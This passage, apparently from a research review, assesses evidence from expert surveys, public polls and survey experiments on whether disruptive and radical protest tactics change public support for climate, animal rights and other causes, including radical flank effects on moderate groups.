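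Respondents may also have had very different protests in mind. The question about the four issues did not define disruptive protest, and one respondent noted that the term could mean blocking traffic, vandalising art or arson. Lisa Mueller of Macalester College called her answers very tentative for this reason. A later question defined disruptive protest as nonviolent action that might inconvenience people, such as a roadblock.

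Even with better questions, the survey would have collected opinions about effects, not measurements of them. Those opinions are also not fully independent of the existing studies. The participants included Davis and Oscar Berglund, who studied Just Stop Oil, and Brent Simpson, who helped run the experiments on contrast between radicals and moderates. Experts may agree because they have read the same studies, so adding their agreement to those studies would count some of the evidence twice.

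Their predictions are also too vague to check easily. The claim that disruption is "somewhat effective" for issues like climate change is much harder to disprove than a prediction that a particular blockade would raise support for a particular law by two points. One respondent refused to answer the questions about backfire because people would present the results as what experts say, when "experts don't know". Ben Kenward, a psychologist at Oxford Brookes University, advised organisers to listen more to experienced activists with a proven record than to social scientists, whose research on such complex systems was still at an early stage.

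The survey is therefore fairly good evidence that many protest scholars think public support matters for well-known issues. It is much weaker evidence that they are right, and the 22 commenters are too few to show what scholars think about popular causes with low public awareness.

### The public's more pessimistic view

The British public is much less optimistic about disruption. In a YouGov poll from February 2023, 78% thought disruptive protests made the protesters less likely to succeed, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. YouGov's *Most Britons* reports that most people who had protested themselves also thought disruption hindered a cause more than it helped.

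The public and the experts were answering different questions, although Social Change Lab was struck by the contradiction between their answers and Özden concluded that people's first reactions are a poor guide to whether a protest works. The public was asked about disruptive protest in general, while the experts' 69% applied only to well-known and popular causes. Most of the experts did not think disruption was effective for well-known but unpopular causes, and nearly half thought that disruptive climate protests backfire. The poll also can't show whether the public expects disruption to do less harm to popular causes.

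Each group knows things the other doesn't. People stuck behind a blockade know how angry they are, but they may not know how ministers will respond or whether they will think more about the issue next month. They may also misjudge each other's views. If most people disliked a protest but still supported its goal, while assuming that everyone else had turned against the goal, a large majority could say the protest had hurt the cause even though support had not fallen.

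Grist argues that the public has a poor record of predicting which movements will succeed, and cites Americans' belief in the 1960s that mass demonstrations were hurting the civil rights cause. That is a good reason not to take the 78% at face value. But people remember the civil rights movement partly because it won so much. To judge the public's predictions, researchers would also need to look at what people said about disruptive movements that failed.

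## Experiments on how sympathisers and opponents judge a disruptive group

Researchers can test some of these predictions by writing several versions of a news story about one protest group, each describing different tactics. Each participant reads one version, chosen at random, and then answers the same questions about the group and its goal. Because the assignment is random, a large difference in answers between versions almost certainly comes from the stories. If participants reported their views of the goal beforehand, researchers can also check whether sympathisers and resistant observers react differently.

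### Activists on the participants' own side

The best-known experiments of this kind are the six in *The activist's dilemma*, by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff. PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020) reports 3,399 participants in total. The causes came from both sides of American politics, and according to *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* (2020), participants read about protests for animal rights, against police violence towards Black people, over abortion, against Donald Trump, and both for and against gun control.

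Some participants read about activists who shared their politics. Conservatives read about anti-abortion protesters blocking the entrance to a clinic, and liberals read about anti-Trump protesters who caused a traffic jam by stopping carloads of Trump supporters from reaching a rally. In both cases the extreme tactics reduced support for the protesters' movement, according to an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Willer was very surprised, because one would expect people to make allowances for activists on their own side. Feinberg added that extreme protest against Trump even made people more willing to support him.

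Sharing the protesters' goal clearly did not guarantee approval. There is weaker evidence that sympathisers and resistant observers withdrew their support at the same rate. The loss of support was largely independent of ideology and earlier views, but the experiments averaged fewer than 600 participants each. Measuring the difference between two groups of equal size as precisely as the average reaction takes four times as many people, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate difference.

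The researchers applied the word "extreme" to the clinic blockade and the traffic jam, which count as disruptive protest, but also to vandalism, threats and physical violence. Their overall result therefore combines disruptive protest with violent protest.

Committed activists seem to see these tactics differently from sympathisers in the general public. In a pilot survey of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and their answers to further questions showed that they expected such tactics to increase public support. The Stanford article suggests that people deeply invested in a movement tend to assume everyone else feels nearly as strongly. If so, activists are poor judges of how the public will react to a blockade, even if most of the public shares their goal.

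### Climate protest and party loyalty

Dylan Bugden's *Does Climate Protest Work?* (2020), an experiment in the United States, fits the usual claim much better. Both peaceful protest and civil disobedience raised support for the climate movement compared with a control group. But *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) points out that the whole gain came from Democrats and independents who accepted that humans cause climate change. *Mona Lisa is not smiling anymore* (Mannoni, 2026) summarises the results by party: Democrats supported both marches and civil disobedience, independents supported only marches, and Republicans were the least supportive whatever the protesters did.

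Civil disobedience therefore seems to have helped mainly among the people most likely to be sympathisers. If it had little effect on everyone else, a popular cause would gain more from it than an unpopular one, because more of the public would respond. However, party is only a loose proxy for sympathy with the goal, and reporting results separately for each party does not test whether the effect differs between parties.

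Much of the apparent conflict between Bugden's results and those of Feinberg and colleagues may come from what each experiment compared. Bugden compared civil disobedience with a control group, while Feinberg and colleagues compared more extreme protests with milder ones. A sit-in could easily win less support than a march but more than no protest at all.

### Opponents who become readier to concede

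Shuman and colleagues (2021) found nearly the reverse of Bugden's pattern in their experiments on constructive disruption. The experiments covered 3,650 people in four settings where a disadvantaged group wanted concessions from an advantaged one. In the first three of their five studies, they compared disruptive protest with no action, ordinary peaceful protest and violent protest. Only disruptive protest raised support for concessions among resistant members of the advantaged group. It did not have the same effect on members who were more open to change.

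In the third study, participants' sense that the protest was disruptive but constructive in its intentions statistically accounted for the effect. The last two studies examined real protests, one of them over two months. People who saw a real protest as constructively disruptive were more supportive of the disadvantaged group, but they were not randomly assigned to see it that way, and people who already supported the group may have judged its intentions more favourably.

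People can like a group less and still concede more to it, which reconciles these results with the loss of support for the movement in *The activist's dilemma*. This accounts less well for the five experiments in which participants also turned against the cause, because supporting a cause is similar to supporting concessions to it. The tactics may explain more of the difference, since protesters who stop women from entering a clinic, or Trump supporters from reaching a rally, are not obviously inviting the other side to negotiate.

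In an older experiment, Connor Huff and Dominika Kruszewska told participants that an organisation had used either occupations or demonstrations. According to Joly and colleagues, the choice of tactic made no significant difference overall to whether people wanted the government to negotiate with the organisation, an outcome close to a concession. A gain among resistant observers could have offset a loss among sympathisers, so this isn't strong evidence against Shuman and colleagues. It does suggest that occupations don't make the public as a whole much keener on negotiating than demonstrations do.

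The theory may also not apply to every movement. Members of an advantaged group know who is asking for a concession and who would have to make it. But climate and animal rights protesters are usually asking for something on behalf of future people or animals, and a driver stuck behind them may not feel advantaged. *Revisiting constructive disruption* (2025) addresses this problem by extending the hypothesis to issue-based movements.

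Evidence from outside the laboratory is also encouraging for the theory. In 2023, Israelis held huge protests against their government's proposed changes to the courts. The protests stayed nonviolent but became more disruptive over time, with roadblocks, strikes and "days of disruption". In *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Large-Scale Disruptive Protests*, Shuman, Cohen-Eick and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,004 Israelis four times during the movement. As the protests grew more disruptive, weak opponents became more supportive of negotiation and compromise, while strong opponents did not. People who had sympathised at the start also reported taking part more.

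The study is useful because it measured concessions and mobilisation together and recorded people's sympathies early on. The rise in participation is also some evidence against the view that disruption puts sympathisers off. But every respondent lived through the same protests, so there was no comparison group of Israelis who saw only quiet marches. Anything else that changed over those months, such as growing alarm about the reforms, could have brought sympathisers out and made weak opponents want a deal.

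How strongly opponents feel matters when the claim is applied to whole issues. Two causes might each have 40% support, but if opposition is mostly weak for one and mostly firm for the other, disruption could win concessions for the first and nothing for the second. A poll that reports only the share in favour would not show this difference.

### Blame for the activists but not the cause

Climate protest is the subject of the most recent experiments, and several suggest that people can resent a blockade without changing their minds about the climate. Joly and colleagues isolated the effect of blocking a road particularly well. In June 2023, about 1,700 people in Germany read a report of a climate protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. The protesters demonstrated in a park beside the ministry in one version, blocked the adjacent street in another, and in a third blocked the street and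 a driver tried to pull one of them away from the others. The researchers kept the other details constant, whereas real blockades and marches usually also differ in size, place and legality.

Readers gave the activists' actions an average score of 8.0 out of 11 when they stayed in the park, 5.9 when they blocked the street, and 5.6 when the driver intervened. Support for their demands was about the same in all three versions. The blockade also had no significant effect on feelings towards Last Generation or Fridays for Future, or on willingness to vote for any major party.

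Joly and colleagues repeated the analysis for eight subgroups, including Green voters, voters for centre-right and right-wing parties, and regular car users. The subgroups started from different opinions but generally reacted to the blockade in the same way. The one notable exception was Green voters, who approved of the activists' actions less when the driver intervened than when nobody interfered. If attacks on protesters win sympathy, their approval should have been higher, but with so many subgroups and questions the result may well be chance.

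The sample was weak because the researchers recruited it through social media and an email list, and it was two-thirds male and leaned left. Comparing subgroups also doesn't directly test whether their reactions differ. Participants' answers about climate policy, collected before they saw the story, would have measured sympathy with the goal more closely than voting or driving does. Even so, the lack of movement among right-leaning voters and car users is mild evidence against extending constructive disruption to climate protest, because a blockade should have pushed these groups towards the protesters' demands.

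Jarren Nylund and colleagues also found that people judged the activists and their cause differently. Anthropocene Magazine describes their two experiments, one with 178 Australian psychology students and the other with a politically representative sample of 511 people in the UK. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or a protest in which activists blockaded property and spray-painted it. Those who read about the extreme protest saw the activists as more immoral, identified with them less and supported their group less. In the British experiment, which had more detailed questions, they also reported more concern about the climate and stronger intentions to act. Nylund stressed that there was no evidence that support for the wider climate movement fell, although the paper's title refers to reduced "movement support".

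Nylund suggested that support for climate action may persist despite people's dislike of the protesters because climate change has become so widely recognised as a problem. This explanation is related to the issue-level claim but weaker, since it holds only that popularity protects a goal from unpopular tactics, not that it makes those tactics useful. To test it, the researchers would also have needed to include less popular causes.

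Martijn van Zomeren, who worked on the constructive disruption experiments, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the findings of Feinberg and colleagues needed further research in other cultural and political contexts. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* provides some, with a much larger experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Some participants learned about a peaceful climate march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport, or damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control group, the extreme protests reduced support for the activist group, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These losses grew as the protests became more extreme.

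This fall in policy support is backfire in the strict sense, on a popular issue and outside the United States. It is also hard to dismiss, because the sample of 8,001 people was large enough to detect a small fall that an experiment with 511 would probably miss.

### Real articles and real money

Invented stories may give people an unrealistic picture of a protest, so some researchers have used real news reports. Mannoni gave half of about 1,000 Italians a news agency report about activists who threw soup at the Mona Lisa's protective glass in January 2024. The other half read nothing about it. More than four in five readers disapproved of the protest, but reading the report had no clear effect on their climate worries, voting intentions or willingness to sign petitions. It also did not change how often people gave a one-euro bonus to an environmental organisation.

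Mannoni asked people to place themselves on a left–right scale before they read the article, then tested whether the effect varied with their position. The study found no detectable variation for any outcome, but Mannoni acknowledges that it was probably too small to find modest differences.

Readers who approved of throwing soup at the Mona Lisa, or were unsure about it, worried more about climate change than the control group and were more willing to join a protest. Readers who disapproved did not differ from the control group on either measure. Mannoni suggests that the protest may have mobilised sympathisers. But this result supports the usual claim less than it seems to, because the control group never gave an opinion on the soup-throwing and so includes people who would have disapproved. The readers who approved or were unsure probably cared more about the climate before they read about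 the protest.

Clara Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes preliminary results from a broader British trial. Vandeweerdt and a collaborator collected mainstream news coverage of disruptive environmental protests over two years and randomly drew 100 articles, giving more weight to those that more people were likely to have read. They compared 2,573 adults who each read one article with 649 who read none. Readers were more likely to name the environment as one of the country's top problems. Support for three environmental policies rose by 3% from a baseline of 47%, while agreement with "I see myself as an environmentalist" fell by 5% from a baseline of 54%. Concern about climate change did not measurably change.

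These results are averages, but they suggest whose answers changed. The fall in the share of people who call themselves environmentalists must come from people who would otherwise have done so, presumably mostly sympathisers, and the rise in policy support must come from people who would otherwise have withheld it. The articles may therefore have embarrassed some sympathisers while winning over some undecided people. Vandeweerdt also suggests a milder explanation for the fall, in which readers only meant that they were not like the environmentalists in the article.

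Giving money is a harder test of support than answering a questionnaire. In *Do Words Matter?*, Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026) let 1,907 people in Britain earn up to £2 by counting zeros in grids of numbers. Participants then read about climate activists who used either moderate or radical tactics, and decided how much of their earnings to give to a climate charity. Those who read about radical tactics rated the activists' behaviour much less acceptable, at 42 out of 100 compared with 58. Yet they gave 20.9% of their earnings, compared with 22.1% in the moderate group, a difference of 1.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.5 to 3.8). This rules out a large loss of donations but not a small one. The study used political orientation and environmental values only as statistical controls, and did not test whether they changed people's reactions.

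### Why the results differ

Nearly all of these experiments found that people think less of protesters who use more disruptive or extreme tactics. The results are much less consistent on whether these tactics change support for the protesters' goal, and on whether existing sympathy with that goal makes any difference.

| Study | Measure of earlier views | Likely sympathisers | Likely resistant observers |
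|---|---|---|---|
| *The activist's dilemma* | Ideology and views on the issue | Less support for the movement | Largely the same loss |
| Bugden | Party and belief in human-caused climate change | Democrats more supportive of the movement after civil disobedience | No gain among Republicans |
| Shuman and colleagues, experiments | Openness to social change | No comparable gain | More support for concessions |
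| Shuman and colleagues, Israel | Initial view of the protests | More participation | More support for compromise, but only among weak opponents |
| Joly and colleagues | Voting and car use | No change in support for the demands | No change in support for the demands |
| Mannoni | Left–right position | No detectable change in climate attitudes | No detectable change in climate attitudes |

The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Bugden measured support for the movement, Shuman and colleagues measured support for concessions, and Joly and colleagues asked about the protesters' demands.

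But differences in the outcomes measured cannot explain why reading about disruption lowered support for climate policies in France and raised it in Britain. Nor can the choice of comparison group, since in both studies that group had not read about a disruptive protest. One possible explanation is that the French stories were about the disruption itself, while the British articles were published newspaper coverage that included a good deal about the harsh legal treatment of activists, which may have made some readers feel sorry for them. The policies also differed, and a carbon tax may lose support more easily than a plan to phase out new petrol and diesel cars. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

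The tactic's severity also matters. In the French experiment, losses grew steadily from milder actions to damage. A researcher who tests only an office occupation will probably find less harm than one who tests vandalism, even if both call the protest "radical" or "extreme". But severity doesn't explain every result, because the activists in Nylund's stories combined a blockade with spray paint and still raised concern about the climate.

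Causes may differ in how easily protest can change people's views of them. According to the Stanford article on *The activist's dilemma*, an extreme protest is unlikely to shift opinion on a question that people have debated in moral terms for decades, such as abortion, but could make people care less about conservation. On this view, the effect of a protest depends on how settled people's opinions are as well as which side most of them take. Mannoni explains the Italian results similarly, arguing that climate policy has become so partisan in Italy that one more article may not change anyone's mind.

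Small choices of wording can also change the result. Feinberg and colleagues think that protesters who hold up signs explaining the urgency of their cause may seem less immoral, so a story that mentions the signs presents them more favourably than one that mentions only the traffic. Bechtoldt and colleagues varied the tone of their stories. Hostile wording made the activists seem less acceptable, by about five points out of 100, and donations were 2.6 percentage points lower, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

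Readers may also interpret the same description differently. In *Allies or Agitators?*, Radnitz and Hsiao (2020) varied a protest group's identity and tactics, and they argue that partisanship affects how people perceive what protesters do. If sympathisers and opponents read the same account of a blockade but picture different events, prior sympathy changes how severe the tactic seems as well as how willing people are to tolerate it.

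The experiments give mixed results on the observer-level version of the claim. Bugden's results suggest that sympathisers respond better, those of Shuman and colleagues suggest a special effect on resistant observers, and the tests by Feinberg and colleagues and by Mannoni found little difference between sympathisers and opponents. Most of the experiments are too small to rule out a modest difference. They provide even less evidence on the issue-level version, because only Feinberg and colleagues tested a wide range of causes, and six experiments are too few to separate a cause's popularity from its other characteristics.

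### What one article cannot show

Experiments guarantee that everyone pays attention to a protest, which real protesters cannot do. In *Feinberg et al., 2020*, a critique of *The activist's dilemma*, James Özden objects that showing every participant a protest removes the main advantage of disruption, which is getting attention. Vandeweerdt told the University of Copenhagen that non-disruptive activism causes no backlash but gets barely any attention, even when many people march.

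Suppose, with invented numbers, that a march raises support by two points among people who hear about it but reaches only 1% of the public. A blockade raises support by half a point among its audience and reaches 30%. An experiment would show that the march is four times as persuasive, but the blockade would add 0.15 points of support across the whole public and the march only 0.02. If the blockade instead lowered support by half a point among its audience, public support would fall by 0.15 points because the blockade reaches so many people.

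Özden's objection therefore holds for support only if a blockade increases support more than no protest at all. An experiment that only compares two protests can't test this. Faunalytics' *The Challenges Of Researching Animal Advocacy Protests* criticises an experiment on anti-vivisection protest because it had no group that saw no protest, so the researchers could not tell whether even the peaceful rally had helped. The British and French experiments both had such a group and reached opposite conclusions about policy support.

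Random assignment also removes what may be one of the most important effects of sympathy, its influence on which news coverage people choose. Sympathisers and resistant observers read the same article in an experiment, but at home they choose different newspapers, and one may read about the activists' demands while the other reads about a delayed ambulance. A real blockade could therefore leave two people further apart even if they would react identically to the same report. An experiment could correctly find no difference in their reactions to that report without detecting this effect.

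Many participants have also read dozens of such articles already. Among the Germans whose story described a demonstration in a park, 23% wrongly remembered that the activists had blocked a street. Joly and colleagues think some of them had come to expect blockades. If months of coverage have already turned people against Last Generation, one more story may have no effect, and the experiment won't measure the support the group had already lost. Small gains from single articles might also add up over a long campaign, or each might fade before the next article appears. Vandeweerdt considers both possible.

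Participants also don't have to live with the consequences of the disruption. They haven't missed a hospital appointment because of the blockade, and they don't need to support a concession to get their road reopened. Their answers may understate both the anger that disruption causes and the pressure it creates. The experiments also largely leave out how the activists' opponents respond. Faunalytics' *Extreme And Effective Aren’t The Same* notes that if police overreact, public opinion can shift towards the protesters even if their own tactics were extreme. The driver in the German story did not cause such a shift, but for ethical reasons Joly and colleagues could not show participants the more serious violence that real protesters have faced.

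## Experiments that place a radical group beside a moderate one

To test for a radical flank effect, researchers describe a moderate group in the same words to every participant and randomly vary the group that appears beside it.

### Radical tactics and radical demands

Simpson and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind. In the first, 1,116 people, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents, read about two animal rights groups. In every version, the second group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, held peaceful demonstrations against the inhumane treatment of farm animals.

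The first group varied in its goal and its tactics. It wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to eating animals. Its activists either held marches and teach-ins or used much more extreme tactics, such as blocking traffic, pouring blood and entrails over meat delivery trucks and, in some cases, advocating violence against farmers.

Average support for the moderate group was 5.25 on a seven-point scale when the first group used radical tactics, compared with 5.01 when it used moderate ones. The first group's radical demand, an end to meat-eating, had no detectable effect on support for the moderate group (p = 0.717), even though it lowered the first group's own support by 1.93 points, compared with 0.95 for radical tactics. So dislike of a radical group doesn't seem to be enough on its own to raise support for a moderate one. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public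 takes actions more seriously than mission statements, which groups write to present themselves well.

The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about the climate. The radical activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderate group was 73 out of 100 when it appeared beside these activists and 69 when it appeared beside peaceful ones. Willingness to attend the moderates' events or sign their petitions was also about four points higher beside the radical activists. Again, it made no difference whether the other group wanted to phase out fossil fuels over 15 years or end their use within one year.

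The moderates' gain in support was small in both experiments, at about 0.14 standard deviations (written d ≈ 0.14). The standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and researchers often divide the difference between two averages by it to compare results on different scales. If you picked one person at random from each version, the one who had read about radical tactics would be the stronger supporter of the moderates about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics made no difference.

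The moderates also gained much less support than the radicals lost. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the radical group about four times as much as they raised support for the moderates. Such tactics might still help a movement if only its moderates need public support.

Radical tactics increased support for the moderate groups but not for the movements' goals. They had no detectable effect, positive or negative, on people's intentions to eat less meat or on their support for climate policies.

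### Why the moderates gained

In both experiments, when the other group used radical tactics, people saw the moderates as less radical and identified with them more. These changes statistically accounted for the rise in support. But Simpson and colleagues measured identification without changing it directly, so people may have identified with the moderates because they supported them.

The climate experiment also contained a hint of guilt by association. Participants who read about radical tactics expected other people to support the moderates more. After the researchers accounted for this belief, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support for the moderates was negative. Contrast and guilt by association may therefore occur together, with contrast slightly stronger in this experiment.

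The moderate group's gain did not detectably depend on participants' party in either experiment. This is fairly good evidence against an extreme difference, because the climate experiment would have had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gain that was twice the average in one half of the participants and absent in the other. It could easily have missed a smaller difference. Party is also a poor guide to sympathy with the animal cause, since many Republicans dislike cruelty to animals too.

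### Goal sympathy in Britain and the United States

Dasch and colleagues measured sympathy with environmental goals more directly, but only after participants had read about the protests. In their British experiment, 485 people read about a campaign over sustainable catering at a university. In two versions, a group called PlanetVeg held a peaceful demonstration and emailed staff and students. A second group, SuperGreens, either did similar things or harassed people who ignored its petition and held a demonstration that injured a security guard. In a third version, both groups were violent, so the researchers could test whether moderates also affect the standing of radicals.

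Support for PlanetVeg rose from 3.36 to 4.12 on a seven-point scale when SuperGreens was violent. This effect (d = 0.50) was more than three times as large as the one Simpson and colleagues found. Identification with PlanetVeg also rose (d = 0.31). The paper's table of averages appears to have two identification scores swapped, because the printed scores would give a much larger rise.

However, people saw PlanetVeg as slightly more extreme when it appeared beside a violent group, at 2.32 compared with 2.08. Simpson and colleagues found the opposite, so the two papers agree that moderates can gain but not entirely on why.

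The British experiment could not show whether sympathy mattered because only about 33 people, split across three versions of the story, scored at or below the midpoint of the sympathy scale.

Participants in the American experiment held a wider range of views. Its moderate group, Green Uintah, wore protest T-shirts to a speech by the mayor and hung banners outside fracking companies. In the violent version, a second group called Stop Fracking rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed property at a fracking site. Average support for Green Uintah was 3.83 when the second group was violent and 3.56 when it was peaceful, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.156).

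This comparison may have failed to reproduce the British result because it had too few people. It had 305, and a study needs around 1,600 for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14. The effect it found (d = 0.16) was about the same size as the significant ones in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues.

The test of sympathy has the same problem. The moderates gained about half a point among sympathisers and almost nothing among resistant observers, but the difference between these gains was not statistically significant. Each estimated gain had a standard error, or typical margin of sampling error, of about 0.2 points, and the difference combines the errors in both. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from about −0.1 to 1.1 points, so the moderates may have gained a full point more among sympathisers than among resistant observers, or the same amount in both groups.

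The resistant observers were also only slightly unsympathetic to environmental goals. Dasch and colleagues fitted a statistical model to everyone's answers, rather than dividing participants into two groups, and used it to estimate support at one standard deviation above and below average sympathy. Those points were about 6.7 and 3.4 on the seven-point sympathy scale. Because 3.4 is just below neutral, the study compares keen environmentalists with lukewarm people and provides little evidence about people who firmly reject environmental goals.

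### How sympathisers reacted to violence

Sympathy made a clearer difference to support for the radicals. When Stop Fracking was violent instead of peaceful, support for it fell by 2.18 points among sympathisers and 1.16 among resistant observers. This time the interaction between sympathy and tactics was significant (p = 0.001).

Violence reduced support for the group by more points among sympathisers, but resistant observers had less support to withdraw. According to the model, support fell from about 4.7 to 2.6 among sympathisers and from about 2.5 to 1.4 among resistant observers, on a scale whose lowest score was 1. Sympathisers therefore withdrew nearly 60% of the support they could have withdrawn, while resistant observers withdrew about 75%, so sympathisers were more forgiving by this measure. They supported the violent activists about as much as resistant observers supported the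 peaceful ones.

Dasch and colleagues made this problem worse by defining support as willingness to join a group's protests, give it money or share its posts. Someone who would never do any of these things for an anti-fracking group can't become less willing after a riot, however angry it makes them. A question about whether the police should break up the group's protests might have revealed a stronger reaction from resistant observers.

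The violent group also received lower support beside a peaceful group (an average of 1.91) than beside another violent one (2.70). The loss was larger among sympathisers (0.88 points) than among resistant observers (0.45), but the interaction was not significant (p = 0.150). The equivalent test for identification with the radicals was borderline (p = 0.050). The paper's general conclusion that sympathy changes the size of flank effects is therefore stronger than most of its evidence supports. Its firmest result is about how people judge violence, which would matter even in a movement without moderates.

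When Dasch and colleagues adjusted for what each participant thought of the other group, moderates gained support and radicals lost it in both countries. But the adjustment is risky, because the violence itself changes people's opinion of the other group. For example, it compares a person who rated violent activists a three with a person who rated peaceful activists a three. The first person probably likes environmental activists more in general, and would probably have supported the moderates more anyway.

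### An attempt to repeat the British result

Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the catering experiment at Stanford University with 127 Americans but left out the version in which both groups were violent. Support for PlanetVeg was almost the same whether SuperGreens was peaceful or violent (d = 0.03, p = 0.855).

The 95% confidence interval for this effect runs from about −0.3 to 0.4. The replication is therefore consistent with an effect of 0.14 but hard to reconcile with one of 0.50. Kane also notes that the new sample had fewer women and conservatives than the original, and that many participants may not have read the questions carefully.

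Kane also tested whether sympathy mattered. Each extra point of sympathy was associated with an extra gain of 0.29 points for the moderates. The direction was the same as in the anti-fracking experiment, but the result was again not statistically significant (p = 0.134).

Another complication is that Kane, like the original researchers, asked about sympathy after people had read the story. Average sympathy, calculated from the published regression results, was about 4.7 among people who read about the violent group and 5.5 among those who read only about peaceful ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred.

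More environmentalists may have read the peaceful version by chance, which would have hidden a gain for the moderates. Among people with the same average level of sympathy, PlanetVeg had about 0.6 points more support when SuperGreens was violent. But the violent story may instead have made people less willing to express concern for the environment. In that case, the violence harmed the wider cause, which cancelled out the benefit of contrast. Asking about sympathy before the story would have shown which explanation was right.

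### Moderates who disown the radicals

The moderates in these experiments never commented on the radicals, though real moderate groups usually have to because journalists ask them. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, varied whether a moderate climate group distanced itself from another group's actions or endorsed them, and whether the other group used moderate or radical tactics.

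Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group only when it distanced itself from the radicals. The gain was about half a standard deviation, much larger than the gains in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues. When the moderates endorsed the radicals, there was almost no gain. People saw the moderates who distanced themselves as less radical and identified with them more, which fits the contrast explanation.

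The relationship between the radical and moderate groups may matter more than the audience's sympathy, and moderates have some control over it. Dasch and colleagues thought it might explain why their American and British results differed. Their American story said the two groups had split over tactics, while the British one mentioned no shared history.

Disowning the radicals can do harm that a survey experiment doesn't measure. It may start a public quarrel within the movement or make it easier for a government to imprison the radicals. It also works only if people hear about it. Participants in Austria read the moderates' statement, but newspaper readers may never see it.

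### Larger samples and less violent radicals

The experiments that simply placed two groups side by side gave quite different estimates of the moderates' gain, but the larger ones agreed closely.

| Experiment | People compared | Gain for moderates (d) | Did the gain depend on earlier views? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | 0.14 | No detectable difference by party |
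| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | 0.14 | No detectable difference by party |
| Dasch and colleagues, Britain | 319 | 0.50 | Too few resistant observers to test |
| Dasch and colleagues, United States | 305 | 0.16 | Larger among sympathisers, but not significantly |
| Kane | 127 | 0.03 | Larger among sympathisers, but not significantly |

The strongest evidence against a general benefit for moderates comes from *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, the French experiment with 8,001 people. It found no evidence that extreme protests increased support for a more moderate climate group. Based on the other experiments alone, a gain of about 0.14 would be a reasonable estimate, and the French experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect of that size if its five versions had similar numbers of readers.

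One possible reason for the disagreement is that the French protests also reduced support for climate policies, while the radicals in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues did not. Moderates might gain from looking reasonable but lose as much because people support the cause less. The comparisons also differed, since the French researchers compared extreme protests with a control condition, whereas Simpson and colleagues compared a radical group with another moderate one.

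According to Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, the 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen found that radicals usually either help or hurt moderates. The French result, which showed no change, is an exception. Such exceptions may be more common than the review suggests, since studies that find no effect are often harder to publish.

Nearly all the evidence of a gain comes from stories in which radicals damaged property, harassed people or worse. The German experiment by Joly and colleagues is more relevant to disruptive protest, because its activists only blocked a road. The blockade did not change feelings towards the moderate group Fridays for Future, but fewer than 600 people read each version, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.14. A peaceful blockade may also be too weak a contrast to make a march look more reasonable.

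Fridays for Future is also a real organisation that most Germans already had opinions about. Mayrhofer and colleagues argue that experiments with fictional groups capture people's first reactions, which may fade or change as they hear more. Comments in left-leaning German outlets differed from those in right-leaning ones, but Simpson and colleagues found no such split between Democrats and Republicans. They gave everyone the same neutral description of the moderates, so politics may affect the moderates' gain mainly through what people read about them.

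These experiments are even less informative about the issue-level version of the claim. The moderates gained as much for animal rights as for the climate, but this is little evidence that a cause's popularity doesn't matter, because the two moderate groups were about equally popular. The moderate animal rights group only opposed cruelty, and beside peaceful activists its average support was equivalent to 67 out of 100, compared with 69 for the climate group. A fair test would need moderates whose own goal most people reject, such as a polite group that campaigns against vaccination. Seeing a more violent group might make these moderates look reasonable or confirm what people already thought of them.

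## Climate: surveys taken before and after disruptive campaigns

Surveys taken before and after real campaigns can capture some of what experiments leave out, such as people choosing their own news. But researchers can't control who hears about the protest or what else is in the news that week.

### The broad goal and the licence demand

Climate change appears to be a popular cause in Britain. British concern about it stayed high from 2021 to 2025 in the YouGov polls that Berglund and colleagues compiled, and in 2023 even 74% of people who had voted Conservative called the issue important. Most Britons still supported investment in renewable energy in 2026.

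Just Stop Oil, which began in 2022, made a more contentious demand, an end to licences for new oil, gas and coal projects. Support for that demand depends on the date, the place and the wording of the question. YouGov's *Would you support or oppose a ban on new oil and gas* (2025) put the question to 4,505 adults in Britain. A year later, YouGov's *Scots tend to oppose the existing ban on new developments* gave figures for Scotland, and GB News' *More than half of Scots think North Sea drilling is more important* reported those for England and Wales. The polling company Opinium ran a survey for the industry's trade body, Offshore Energies UK, which published the results in *New Prime Minister urged to change course as poll shows overwhelming support* (2026).

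| Poll | Favoured a ban | Opposed a ban |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Britain, February 2025 | 39% | 33% |
| YouGov, England and Wales, April 2026 | 38% | 39% |
| YouGov, Scotland, April 2026 | 37% | 45% |
| Opinium for the oil and gas industry, July 2026 | 24% | 49% |

The industry's poll let people choose to follow "Norway's Labour government" in allowing new licences, which may have made drilling sound more respectable to people on the left. But YouGov's own figures also moved against a ban after February 2025. Just Stop Oil announced the end of its disruptive protests the following month, so a backlash against new protests probably doesn't explain the shift. The Iran war, which pushed up energy prices, is a more likely explanation. Politicians and newspapers used the crisis to argue for more drilling, according to Carbon Brief's *Nine false or misleading myths about North Sea oil and gas*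 (2026).

The demand also divides people who might otherwise count as sympathisers. Ipsos found that 44% of 2024 Labour voters supported more drilling licences. Most surveys around protests asked about concern for the climate or about several policies together, so they are better evidence of public support for the broad goal than of opinion on the licences.

### Feelings about the radicals and the moderates

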